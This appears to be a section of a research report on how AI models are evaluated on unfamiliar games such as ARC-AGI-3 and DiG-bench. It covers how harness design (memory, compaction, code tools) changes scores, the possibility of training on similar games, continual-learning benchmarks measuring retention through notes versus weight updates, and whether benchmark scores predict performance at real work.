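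Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 out of 70, although it had scored only 0.40% on ARC-AGI-3. The difference seems to come partly from how the games were presented to it. Battleday and colleagues rewrote five public ARC-AGI-3 games as text games, and Gemini beat every level of all five in about as many steps as people took. Banwait found a similar effect on the first level of ls20, in a comparison he ran only once. Gemini used up 200 to 300 actions without winning when it received the picture as a grid of numbers, but needed only 12 to 24 to win when it could see the picture.

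The very low scores at launch therefore made models look worse at learning rules than they were. Some of the rise since then may come from models perceiving the grid better. But the rewritten games are an imperfect control, because a text version can make it obvious which cells form an object, the five games came from the easier public set, and Battleday and colleagues' software let models keep their reasoning from turn to turn.

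### Whether success on ARC-AGI-3 carries over

Prime Agent, a harness running Claude Opus 5, scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, according to its developers. Battleday and colleagues tested it on the two hardest groups of DiG-bench games, where it did no better than Opus 5 with a simple harness.

Prime Agent's advantage may be specific to ARC-AGI-3, or it may come from helping with problems that DiG-bench doesn't test. An ARC-AGI-3 game can produce more pictures than fit in a model's input, whereas most DiG-bench games are short enough for the model to see the complete history. The result shows that a high ARC-AGI-3 score doesn't guarantee success at discovering harder rules, but it doesn't show that Prime Agent exploits some peculiarity of ARC-AGI-3.

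Han and colleagues built VISTA, a harness that gives a model the pictures themselves and lets it look back at earlier ones. With it, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. When they redrew the games in three dimensions without changing the rules, the score fell to 84%. The model took 20,640 actions, compared with a human baseline of 17,135 for the original versions. Its success didn't depend on recognizing exact pictures, but the new appearance made it less efficient. There are no human scores for the three-dimensional versions, so we can't tell whether people's scores would have fallen as much.

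Han and colleagues also tested VISTA on AI GameStore, a set of browser games adapted from games people play. The test sets the median human score on each game to 100 and combines the results with a geometric mean, so a single very high score raises the total less than it would with an ordinary average. GPT-5.6 Sol with VISTA scored above the human median on the ten public games, and well above what the same model scored with a minimal harness.

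AI GameStore is a weaker test of discovery than ARC-AGI-3, because the player gets a description of each game and its controls. VISTA's performance there is still useful evidence that it works beyond ARC-AGI-3's grids. Han and colleagues got a similar result on GameWorld, a set of 34 browser games covering 170 tasks, where the model did better than novice human players.

None of these tests included GPT-6 Astra. Battleday and colleagues finished their model runs on 11 August 2026, three weeks before Astra was released, so DiG-bench doesn't yet show whether Astra's large gain carries over to a different kind of game.

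### The suspicion of training on similar games

Battleday and colleagues speculate that AI companies now train their models by reinforcement learning in such a vast range of simulated environments that a new short game may resemble a mixture of ones the model has already practised. This concern is broader than ARC Prize's worry about training on lookalike games. Han and colleagues separately acknowledge that their models came out after the public ARC-AGI-3 games, which could have been in the training data.

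Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40% on ARC-AGI-3 and had 18 wins on DiG-bench, while Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% and had 50 wins. If companies had trained their models only on copies of ARC-AGI-3, the gap on DiG-bench should have been much smaller, since DiG-bench has no coloured grids. But practice on many kinds of small game could explain both gaps, and the models come from different companies, so they may differ in many other ways.

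Liu and colleagues also found that the models recognized between 7% and 11% of the rules before those rules had taken effect, compared with 4% for people. They attribute such early recognition to prior knowledge. For the models, that knowledge could include the public games themselves, though Liu and colleagues don't interpret the result this way. If the measurement were repeated on unpublished games and the models' rate fell sharply while people's stayed the same, previous exposure would be the likely reason.

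A different test would use rules that contradict familiar expectations, as Liu and colleagues recommend for future benchmarks. In ordinary games, walls block movement and collecting things is usually good. A designer could write pairs of equally complex games, one with familiar rules and one with strange rules. People would probably need more actions for the strange game too, but if the increase were much larger for models, this would suggest that models rely on practice with common game rules.

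The most direct way to test whether genre-specific training explains the gain is to train two copies of a model identically, except that only one practises on small games, and compare them on ARC-AGI-3 and DiG-bench. Only an AI company could easily do this. If the copy without the practice did nearly as well, such training could not explain much of the gain. If it did far worse, the company could then give both copies a task that is clearly not a game, such as learning to operate unfamiliar laboratory equipment, to see whether the practice had helped only with games.

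## What counts as the system: memory, tools and surrounding software

ARC Prize published two ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The model, games and scoring rule were the same, but the harness was different. The harness is the software that passes the game to the model and controls what information the model gets about its earlier moves. How well Astra did therefore depends on whether the test measures the model alone or the model with its harness.

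### What each harness keeps between moves

A language model carries nothing over from one request to the next, so it needs software to send it a record of its earlier moves.

With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model receives the current grid and the record so far. It reasons privately, then writes a reply containing an action and any notes for later moves. The harness carries out the action and adds the reply to the record but discards the reasoning, so on the next move the model can read its notes but not the reasoning behind them.

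According to OpenAI, the version in use in July also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold about 42 grids at one character per cell. The human baseline for the public games averages about 94 actions per level, so a model could easily lose the record of a level's start before finishing the level.

The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer. Each request to Astra includes its earlier reasoning, in a form ARC Prize can't read. When the conversation grows too long, the software replaces it with a summary (compaction) instead of deleting the oldest part.

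ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort with each harness:

| Reasoning effort | Standard: score (%) | Provider Adapter: score (%) | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | $37,317 | $18,147 |
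| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | $26,098 | $17,332 |

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The article also corrects a comparison that many outlets, including The Next Web, had made between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with the 62.7% Astra scored on that harness.

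The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every effort level. Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter on the 167 combinations of game and effort level that it solved with both harnesses. All twelve runs still cost more than the $10,000 limit per run in ARC Prize's current testing policy.

Oddly, with the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. Perhaps a model that can't reason privately works through the problem in its reply, which the harness keeps, while a model on low effort does that work in private reasoning, which is lost. Each score comes from a single run, so chance may also have contributed.

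### OpenAI's two settings

OpenAI had found the same problem in July. GPT-5.6 Sol had done badly on ARC-AGI-3, although it could beat commercial video games such as *Pokémon FireRed*. OpenAI's researchers reviewed its attempts and saw that it spent a long time on each action and made little progress. They traced much of its confusion to the harness, which made it work out the game again on every move.

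OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products, retained reasoning and compaction. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. It reasoned for less time before each action and followed its plans more consistently. OpenAI did not give a score for either setting alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

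OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so the official harness tested Sol under conditions its training had not prepared it for. Part of its low score therefore came from a lack of robustness to losing its own reasoning, which is a real weakness but different from being unable to learn a game. The same loss might also help explain ARC Prize's earlier finding that GPT-5.5 considered many theories about a game without committing to one.

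The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports Chollet's response. He accepted general-purpose settings that OpenAI had not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that any outside developer could use. He ruled out harnesses built to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He said that letting each company use different settings might make comparisons unequal, but considered this acceptable if the settings and costs were clearly reported. ARC Prize now labels the scores from its two harnesses and reports them separately.

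Chollet's rule leaves many cases unclear. Codex and Claude Code, the programming tools sold by OpenAI and Anthropic, are general-purpose and open to any customer, so they seem to pass. But they let a model save files and run programs, which is much more than giving it back its own reasoning. ARC Prize turns such tools off by default.

When Astra could run code, in a harness called PRO-LONG, it built a set of programs for each game. In tu93, the maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, one for combat, one for moving patrols, and one to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

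### The Duke harness

ARC Prize had kept custom harnesses out of its official scores partly because of an early experiment. It hired researchers to build harnesses with access to only three public games, then tested the harnesses on the whole public set. A team at Duke University built one that lets the model write Python programs to search its record of earlier moves, so the model doesn't have to fit every grid into its input.

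On a variant of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the Duke harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, bp35, it scored 0% with and without it. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that the model could evidently perceive the grids well enough to play, since it solved one game almost perfectly. It also concludes that scores from a hand-built harness are a poor measure of progress towards AGI, because the harness's success on games its builders have seen doesn't carry over to others.

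The first conclusion is sound, at least for tr87, but the second doesn't follow from these two results. The Decoder described one game as known and the other as unfamiliar, but neither was among the three the researchers had been given. If the researchers had seen neither game, the 97.1% is evidence that a harness can help with an unseen game. The failure on bp35 may just reflect the game's difficulty, since few of the people who tried it finished.

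A similar harness achieved little with a weaker model. Tufa Labs' entry, which used a small open model that plays by writing and running Python, won ARC Prize's first milestone prize of 2026 but scored only 1.21% on the hidden games.

### Programs that model the game

Several later harnesses have the model write a program that predicts what each action will do. The model can try out moves in the program without adding to its action count, because ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions in the real game. It can also check the program against its record of past moves, and a wrong prediction shows that the model has misunderstood a rule.

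Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four versions of an agent built on Codex. All four could run code. The first had to keep a written description of the game. The second also had to maintain a program that modelled it, and the third received repeated instructions to simplify that program. The fourth added tools that replayed every recorded move and checked whether the program reproduced each screen exactly. Their average scores on the 25 public games were:

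| Model and effort | Written description (%) | Program (%) | With simplification (%) | With checking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

The version with checking scored highest in all four rows, though sometimes by less than two points. Requiring a program without supplying the checking tools lowered the score in three of the four. A better model or more reasoning often made a larger difference than the version did. Rodionov ran each combination only once, and in one run the version with checking scored 5% on a game where it scored between 48% and 100% in the other three rows. One such failure can lower a 25-game average by almost four points.

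*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer benefit. Its harness checks the model's program against past moves, uses the program to search for a plan, and stops following the plan as soon as a prediction fails. With Claude Opus 4.8, it scored 72.9% on the ten public games with the longest human baselines. Replacing the program with written notes lowered the score to 58.8%. Removing the check on each move lowered it most, to 52.4%. In one level of ls20, the agent without this check assumed it could reuse a refuelling station, made 42 more moves after its first failed prediction, and ran out of energy.

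Rodionov's agents received no instruction to check their predictions during play, which may explain part of the disagreement. The models and games also differed. With GPT-5.6 Sol, written notes were nearly enough on their own, as these scores at maximum effort show:

| Harness | GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games (%) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Standard harness | 13.3 | OpenAI |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3 | OpenAI |
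| Codex | 62.3 | Zeng and colleagues |
| Codex, instructed to keep a written description | 96.0 | Rodionov |
| Schema | 96.7 | Zeng and colleagues |
| Codex, with a program checked against past moves | 98.8 | Rodionov |

Sol could save files and run code in all of the last four set-ups, so access to tools can't explain the rise from 62.3% to 96.0%. Rodionov's instructions on how to study a game may account for much of it, although the two studies may have differed in other ways, such as the number of actions they allowed.

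All these scores come from games that were public before Sol's release. Rodionov removed the games' names and every mention of ARC from what the agent could see, but Sol might still have recognised a game from its pictures. Schema also helped with games that use text instead of coloured grids. Zeng and colleagues tested it on the 21 public DiG-bench games, where Astra, at medium effort, won 19 with Schema and 11 with a basic harness.

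ARC Prize's documents conflict on what public scores imply for hidden games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the private games as much harder, whereas ARC Prize's current testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. The scores support *ARC-AGI-3*, since with the Standard harness, Sol and Claude Opus 5 both did better on the public games, and so did Astra. *Algebraic World Model* (Pan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports Astra's public score as 68.3%.

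### Models that build their own harness

If people have to design a new harness for each kind of task, they are doing some of the adaptation. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) tested whether models could do this work themselves. Each model wrote a harness from a minimal starting point, received records of its play on five public games, and revised the harness twice. The researchers tested every version on the other 20 public games, without giving the model any feedback from them. They tried nine combinations of model and effort level, three times each.

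The two revisions raised the average score by 8.4 points on the five practice games but by only 2.8 points on the others. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from −1.4 to 7.4, so the revisions may not have helped on average on those games, where 15 of the 27 harnesses improved and 12 got worse. The models could have left a harness unchanged but never did. Choosing whichever version had scored best on the practice games would have raised the gain on the other games to 4.5 points, though Lehmann and Vahdati devised this rule after seeing the results.

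In one case resembling OpenAI's experiment in reverse, Sol built a harness in which each request continued from the previous response, then revised it to make separate requests with limited notes. The cost per game fell from $31.39 to $7.18, but the score fell from 44.0% to 22.0%.

The harnesses that Claude Opus 5 built averaged 40.0% after two revisions, while Tycho, a harness designed under human direction, scored 100% with the same model on the public games. Astra's own harnesses scored 92.6% to 97.6%. Neither a good harness nor a good model was enough by itself. Two other models, Terra and Luna, gained nothing from harnesses that Sol had built, and Sol scored close to zero with harnesses that Claude Sonnet had built.

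### A forgetful player, a notebook and a strategy guide

Suppose a person plays an ARC-AGI-3 game but forgets every thought as soon as she makes a move. She can see the screen and a list of her moves, but she doesn't know why she made them. She would probably do badly, but that wouldn't mean she reasons poorly.

If she has a notebook, her result also depends on what she writes in it. A careful player who knew about her condition would write down her plan and the rules she had found, and might do quite well. The Standard harness puts a model in roughly this position, though in July it also removed the oldest notes. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

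That seems reasonable if the player knows that she will forget. The prompt published in *ARC-AGI-3* told models that the harness would carry their whole reply to the next turn, but did not warn them that they would lose their private reasoning. ARC Prize could add the warning and test Astra again. A large improvement would suggest that the model could already keep good notes, but that the original prompt hadn't made clear how much it needed them.

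The Provider Adapter is more like giving the player back her ordinary memory, and compaction keeps the gist of a long session. As ARC Prize describes it, this harness returns only what the model has already seen or worked out, so it adds no knowledge of the game. Pan and colleagues list the Provider Adapter run as one in which Astra executed code, but ARC Prize's description doesn't mention code execution.

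The software around a model can contain another expert's experience, as a strategy guide does. ARC Prize's demonstration software is an extreme case because it replays human moves, which gives the system the answers. A harness with built-in strategies for ARC-AGI-3 gives it help that applies to the whole genre of games. In Chollet's formula, both raise the system's priors, so they should lower the credit it gets for learning.

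The program-writing harnesses fall between a notebook and a guide. They supply a computer for working out moves, along with advice such as testing predictions and preferring simple rules. This is good advice for any unfamiliar machine, but some of it came from watching models fail at these games. After a long run of failures on a first level, for example, the agent in one of Rodionov's later versions receives a hint that it may be missing a simple visual clue. A harness that a model builds for itself is like a guide that a player writes from what she learned in five practice games, which count as experience.

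The 99.9% is the better figure for judging whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game, because people also keep their thoughts from one move to the next. The 62.7% is the right one for comparing Astra with models that ARC Prize has tested only with the Standard harness. Astra's memory can reasonably be counted as part of the system, as a person's memory is part of her. Engineers at OpenAI designed that memory, but engineers also designed the training that produced Astra's weights, and any outside developer can use the same memory features.

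### Actions, tokens, money and energy

Harnesses often save actions in the game by using more computation. With Sol at maximum effort, Rodionov's version with written notes finished all the public games in 10,111 actions. The version that checked its program took 7,758, or 23% fewer, but used 3.4 times as many tokens, weighted by price. The extra checking would make sense for experiments on expensive laboratory equipment, but hardly for a free computer game.

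Even the number of actions depends on what researchers count. The system built by Pan and colleagues, which adds mathematical proofs to the program-writing approach, finished the public games in 7,448 scored actions, 43% of the human baseline. In 22 of the 25 games, however, the scored attempt came after unscored play. Including that play, the total was 24,604 actions, or 144% of the baseline. The total is the fairer comparison because the human baseline comes from people playing each game for the first time.

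Astra's 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, 27 times what ARC Prize paid people for each game they tried, before bonuses. People finished only 42% of their attempts at the public games, and at that rate each finished game cost about $35, including the bonus. Lehmann and Vahdati cite a harness called Retrodict that scored 99.86% on the public games with Sol, an older model, at a reported cost of about $26 per game. If that figure is accurate, a good harness had already made Sol cheaper than people for each game finished.

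Cost is a poor guide to a harness's quality, though. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where developers report their own results, one program-writing agent scored 78.4% on the public games for $1,040 and another scored 19.8% for $115. Cost also depends on how developers pay. Rodionov used subscriptions, and found in early tests that paying per request cost about five times what the token counts from the subscription runs implied.

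ARC Prize also estimates the energy that a tester's brain uses. At 20 watts for 90 minutes, the electricity would cost about 0.6 cents, or 0.067 cents for each of nine games. By that measure, a person is about 500,000 times cheaper than Astra. But the human figure includes only electricity, while Astra's is a retail price that also has to cover chips, buildings and staff. ARC Prize does not say how much electricity Astra used, so their energy use can't be compared directly.

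## Whether learning lasts: retention across tasks

GPT-6 Astra can work out an unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 game in one session, but it starts the next game without what it learned unless some software saves it. Continual learning is the ability to keep improving over a series of tasks without losing earlier skills. Scores on single tasks can't measure this. Even Chollet's formula rates each task separately, so a system that learned every task quickly and then forgot it could still score very high.

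### Why a model starts each task afresh

Suppose a company uses a language model to enter invoices. On Monday the model files a delivery charge under the wrong account, and a bookkeeper corrects it. Because the correction doesn't change the model's weights, the model makes the same mistake in a new conversation on Tuesday.

The company could include all earlier conversations in the model's input. This loses nothing, but the input has a maximum length, and each request costs more as the conversations accumulate.

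The model could also save a note saying where delivery charges go, and the software could show it that note in later conversations. Notes are short and take little compute to use, but the model has to write down the right things, and the software has to find the right note when it's needed.

Finally, the company could update the model's weights by training it further on the bookkeeper's corrections. This takes up no room in the input and might help with kinds of invoice the model has never seen, but it can also damage the model's other skills.

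### Forgetting earlier skills

A neural network uses many of the same weights for different skills, so training it on invoices can make it worse at payroll. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. Mixing old examples into the new training data is a common way to reduce it.

Saving notes does not change a model's weights, but the notes can still interfere with each other. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) had a model repair code and save notes with instructions for later repairs. When it used one set of notes for every kind of repair, it did slightly worse on average than an agent that never updated its notes. Keeping separate notes for each kind of repair raised the average score by 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1.

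Agents that rewrite their own harness can lose far more. *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?* (2026) reports that agents could solve almost none of the bug-fixing tasks in SWE-Bench after adapting their harnesses to SWT-Bench, a benchmark for writing software tests. In *SEAGym* (2026), one revised agent solved only 6 of 80 earlier tasks. The cause was a programming error that broke the agent's messages, so its skills may have been intact.

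### Gain, forgetting and cost saved

Most benchmarks can't measure continual learning because their items have too little in common. A talk published by Snorkel AI gives the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition, where solving the first problem hardly helps with the second.

Even when tasks are related, a rising score doesn't prove that a system has learned, since the later tasks may simply be easier. Researchers therefore run the same system again on the same tasks, but wipe whatever it has kept before each one. This is a reset comparison. For a system that keeps notes, it means deleting them, and for one that updates its weights, it means restoring the original weights. Three measures follow:

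Gain = score with experience − score of the same system when reset

Forgetting = score on an earlier task just after learning it − score on that task later

Share of cost saved = (cost when reset − cost with experience) ÷ cost when reset

If the invoice model gets 90% of Friday's invoices right with its notes and 70% without them, its gain is 20 points. If learning about invoices lowers its payroll score from 85% to 75%, the forgetting is 10 points. If the bookkeeper has to make 12 corrections instead of 30, the notes have reduced corrections by 60%.

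### Continual-ARC

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) applies these ideas to ARC puzzles. Its main test is a stream of 200 puzzles based on 25 rules from ARC-AGI-1. Each rule appears eight times, always with a new grid. A rule typically comes up a few times, disappears, and returns later. Half of the returns come within five puzzles, but the longest gap is 141 puzzles.

The system first receives only an input grid and a label identifying the rule. It can request up to eight example pairs and make up to eight wrong attempts, with a penalty of 1 for each. Failing the puzzle carries a penalty of 16. A system that has retained the rule can therefore answer immediately without penalty.

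To measure learning during the stream, Lenton and colleagues compare the system with its reset and with an imaginary perfect memory, which pays as much as the reset the first time a rule appears and nothing after that:

Share learned = (reset's cost − system's cost) ÷ (reset's cost − perfect memory's cost)

Suppose a system whose memory is erased before each task needs 4 examples every time a rule appears, or 32 over eight appearances. A system with perfect memory would need 4 in total, because it would learn the rule only once. A system that needed 18 would have achieved (32 − 18) ÷ (32 − 4), or half, of the savings possible with perfect memory.

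After the stream, the researchers freeze the system and give it two tests. One has 100 new puzzles that use the 25 rules from the stream and measures memorization. The other has 100 puzzles whose rules never appeared in the stream and measures whether the system has improved at ARC puzzles in general.

Most of the experiments used two inexpensive open models, Qwen3.5-9B and the much stronger GLM-5.3 Flash, with a harness called prime-agent that lets a model run code and save notes. Some runs added expert instructions to write a program for each rule, check it, save it and reuse it. For comparison, two simpler systems automatically saved either the example pairs the model had bought or a working program for each rule. In the last system, Qwen's weights were trained to imitate GLM's replies. The table gives the share of cost each system saved compared with its own reset, with 95% confidence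 intervals:

| What the system keeps | Model | Familiar rules: cost saved (%) | New rules: cost saved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | Qwen | −1 (−4 to 3) | −1 (−5 to 3) |
| Its own notes, average of three runs | GLM | 25 (17 to 33) | 8 (3 to 12) |
| Notes, with expert instructions | Qwen | 3 (−8 to 13) | −1 (−5 to 3) |
| Notes, with expert instructions | GLM | 74 (64 to 84) | 7 (−2 to 16) |
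| Example pairs | Qwen | 37 (26 to 51) | −1 (−5 to 3) |
| Example pairs | GLM | 44 (34 to 57) | −2 (−11 to 6) |
| One program per rule | Qwen | 65 (46 to 86) | 3 (−2 to 9) |
| One program per rule | GLM | 81 (59 to 100) | 5 (−6 to 14) |
| Updated weights | Qwen | 57 (48 to 67) | 29 (23 to 35) |

During the stream, Qwen with updated weights learned 43% of what it could (33% to 54%), while Qwen using its own notes showed no measurable learning.

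### Why the notes helped so little

When the two models wrote their own notes, both saved less than the system that just kept old example pairs. GLM wrote down a rule for every task, but prime-agent displayed only six notes at the start of each puzzle and selected them before the model had identified the puzzle's rule. In one run, GLM returned 154 times to a rule it had notes on, and prime-agent displayed a relevant note only 40 of those times. GLM used 10.6% of its budget when prime-agent displayed the note and 23.7% when it didn't.

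Lenton and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna with three harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort. None of the harnesses produced measurable savings as supplied. Prime-agent, for example, discarded notes at the end of a session unless the model marked them for wider use, which Luna never did. With the expert instructions and high effort, all three produced savings of between 62% and 72% on familiar rules. The models could evidently use good notes but rarely identified what to keep without being told.

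Lenton's employer builds agent systems, though none of the tested harnesses were its own. Some of prime-agent's built-in skills, including one for reviewing its notes, failed to load in these runs. When the researchers repeated some games with the skills installed, the results differed by no more than chance could explain.

The results were similar on harder puzzles. With Kimi K3.1 Pro on ARC-AGI-2, storing one program per rule cut the cost of solving puzzles with familiar rules by 92% but did not reduce it for new rules. On new levels of ARC-AGI-3 games, Kimi solved 65.8% with the prime-agent harness and 25.8% without it. Wiping its notes did not change the 65.8% result, so the harness helped Kimi play each level, but the notes did not contribute to the improvement.

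### Notes and weights from the same teacher

Updating the weights was the only method that clearly helped Qwen with new rules. Qwen solved 13 to 26 of the 100 new puzzles before training and 47 to 52 after. Part of this improvement came from learning to use the harness, which had made untrained Qwen worse. But training also made Qwen better at the puzzles themselves. On the new rules, trained Qwen used 60% of its budget, compared with 73% for the untrained model without a harness and 85% for the reset model.

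Lenton and colleagues then put all 71 files that GLM had stored while playing the same stream into Qwen's input. Qwen saved 64% on familiar rules, about as much as it did with updated weights, but only 2% on new rules (−3% to 7%).

This is weaker evidence than it appears that lasting improvement requires changes to the weights, because the two methods used different material. The files contained about 89,000 tokens, mostly programs and examples for particular rules. The training used 21.3 million tokens of GLM's replies, about 240 times as much, and included GLM's reasoning in situations that Qwen had reached. The advantage of training on new rules may therefore have come from the content of this material as well as from storing it in the weights.

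The training was also expensive, at about $1,250 for computing and GLM's replies, and it depended on a stronger model. When the researchers trained Qwen only on the outcomes of its own games, progress stalled after a few early wins. An employee learning a job may also have a teacher, but she can learn a good deal from the results of her own work too.

In another experiment, the researchers gave GLM 131 short functions from which the stream's rules were built. GLM used them in fewer than a tenth of the puzzles, with no measurable savings, even though notes about general building blocks might be expected to help with new rules.

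No system measurably forgot the rules it had learned. However, each round of weight training included games from the whole stream so far, a standard protection against forgetting. The benchmark also didn't measure whether Qwen had become worse at anything besides ARC puzzles.

The confidence intervals account for the choice of puzzles but not for differences between learning runs. With its own notes, GLM saved 12%, 29% and 37% on familiar rules in three runs, though the company serving the model changed its service after the first. The interval for that first run was −3% to 27%. The weight-training result has better support. Qwen saved 40% on new rules when it learned from two simultaneous streams, each with different rules, and 39% when it learned from four.

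### Practical work and repeated games

Full records of earlier work sometimes help more than notes. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 combinations of model and memory system on six kinds of task, including forecasting sales and fixing software. In one task, the system answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names and can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A system that learns how the database works needs fewer queries. Halfway through, the database is reorganised, which makes some of what the system learned wrong. Systems often kept mistaken early conclusions even after feedback.

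Asawa and colleagues divide the gain by the most the system could have gained. A system that scored 0.2 when reset and 0.4 with experience, out of a possible 1, would have a normalized gain of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 25%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the input had the best result, 25.4%, plus or minus 3.6 points. The same model with a notepad gained 18.2%.

The study concludes that full history beats dedicated memory systems, but the result depended on the model. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with full history and 20.2% with a system that retrieved selected memories. Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better with a notepad than with its full history. These models are now several months old, and the study did not test weight updates.

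*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 20 text games with hidden and often strange rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and working hard doesn't. Systems play each game five or ten times, and improvement is the average score on the last few attempts minus the average on the first few. Kimi K3 improved by 0.3 points on a normalized scale without memory between attempts and by 16.9 with full records of earlier attempts. Claude Opus 5's score fell by 5.1 points without memory and rose by 11.4 with full records. It rose slightly more, by 12.3, with a method that saved short lessons.

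In a more flexible harness, GPT-6 Astra improved by 23.8 points and Claude Opus 5.5 by 23.0. Opus 5.5's best scores averaged 80.1 over three trials. The human average was 84.3, but it counts only the best of 21 to 30 students on each game. The five best students on each game averaged 75.1, so Opus 5.5 did better than most of the students.

Some of the models' improvement came from repeating what had worked. When Li and colleagues changed the characters or layout between attempts but kept the rules, Claude Sonnet 5's improvement per attempt fell from 4.9 points to 2.2. Some systems kept choosing the same menu position after the menu had changed. Opus 5's improvement fell less, from 4.1 points to 3.5, and in one game the model applied a rule learned from earlier bosses to new ones.

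### Whether notes and longer inputs will be enough

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, calls continual learning "a huge bottleneck". He argues that companies struggle to get humanlike work out of language models because the models lack basic abilities, not because of stodgy management. In a later essay, quoted in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he adds that people don't need special training on every piece of software they might use. He concludes that AGI is not imminent if models can't soon learn on the job by themselves.

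Patel also doubts that longer inputs will solve the problem. According to TBPN Digest's interview summary, *Dwarkesh Patel* (2025), he said that the computation needed for attention, the step in which a model relates each part of its input to the others, grows with the square of the input's length. Going from 2 million tokens to 1 billion would make the input 500 times as long, but attention would take 250,000 times as much computation. This is a good argument against keeping every word, but a weaker one against notes, which are meant to make that unnecessary.

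Miessler, in *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI*, replies that the limits Patel describes exist only for people who don't use the technology fully. Continual-ARC partly supports Miessler, since better instructions raised GLM's saving on familiar rules from 25% to 74% with the same model and harness. But people who already knew what the task required wrote those instructions, whereas a new employee usually has to work out for herself what is worth remembering. The instructions also brought no measurable saving on new rules.

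Researchers would need a longer test to settle the dispute. Continual-ARC has 200 puzzles per stream, and each task in Continual Learning Bench has only tens of problems. A company could give two copies of a strong model the same office work and the same corrections for a year. Both copies would keep records and notes, but only one would also update its weights. Every month, the company would test both copies, a reset copy and a newly hired person on familiar jobs, jobs from the first month and jobs of a kind none of them had done.

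If the copy with notes improved as much as the new employee on all three, the results would favour Miessler's side. If that copy improved only on jobs its notes described, while the copy with updated weights kept getting better at new ones, that would suggest notes are not enough. Patel's claim that something basic is missing would be strongest if the employee kept improving and both copies levelled off.

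## From benchmark scores to work in the world

A model that quickly learns an unfamiliar game may or may not quickly learn an unfamiliar job. A test has predictive validity if its scores predict how well systems perform outside the test.

It is easier to predict which of two models will do better at work than how well either will do. Suppose three models complete 60%, 70% and 80% of the tasks in a test, but only 10%, 15% and 20% of similar tasks at a company. The test ranks them correctly, but a manager who expected the best model to complete 80% of the company's tasks would be badly wrong.

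A test of adaptation should also predict something that ordinary tests don't. Psychologists call this incremental validity:

Incremental validity = R²(ordinary scores and adaptation score) − R²(ordinary scores alone)

R² is the share of the variation in models' results at work that the scores account for. If ordinary scores account for 60% of the variation, and adding an adaptation score raises this to 70%, the incremental validity is 10 percentage points. If R² stays at 60%, the adaptation test adds no predictive value beyond the ordinary scores, even if its scores alone correlate well with results at work.

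### How test tasks differ from work

In a typical test, the invoice model from the previous section would get a hundred invoices, a full list of accounts and a clear instruction to match each invoice to an account, and a program would compare its entries with an answer key. At work, a manager might ask it to "sort out the supplier accounts" without explaining what that means. No program can check whether a polite email was the right response to a disputed charge. Tax rules may change in April, and a payment to the wrong supplier may be hard to get back. Other people also react to what the model does, so a supplier it once paid early may start asking for early payment every month.

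Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmarks favour tasks that researchers can specify precisely and grade automatically, so scores can overstate or understate what a system can do in practice. AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* gives an example of understatement, in which an agent fails a task it could otherwise do because a website shows it a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out programs.

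ARC-AGI-3 removes one of these differences, because the player has to discover the goal, but the others remain. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite endings, and that they don't represent the complexity of the real world. A wasted move only reduces efficiency, and no other people are involved.

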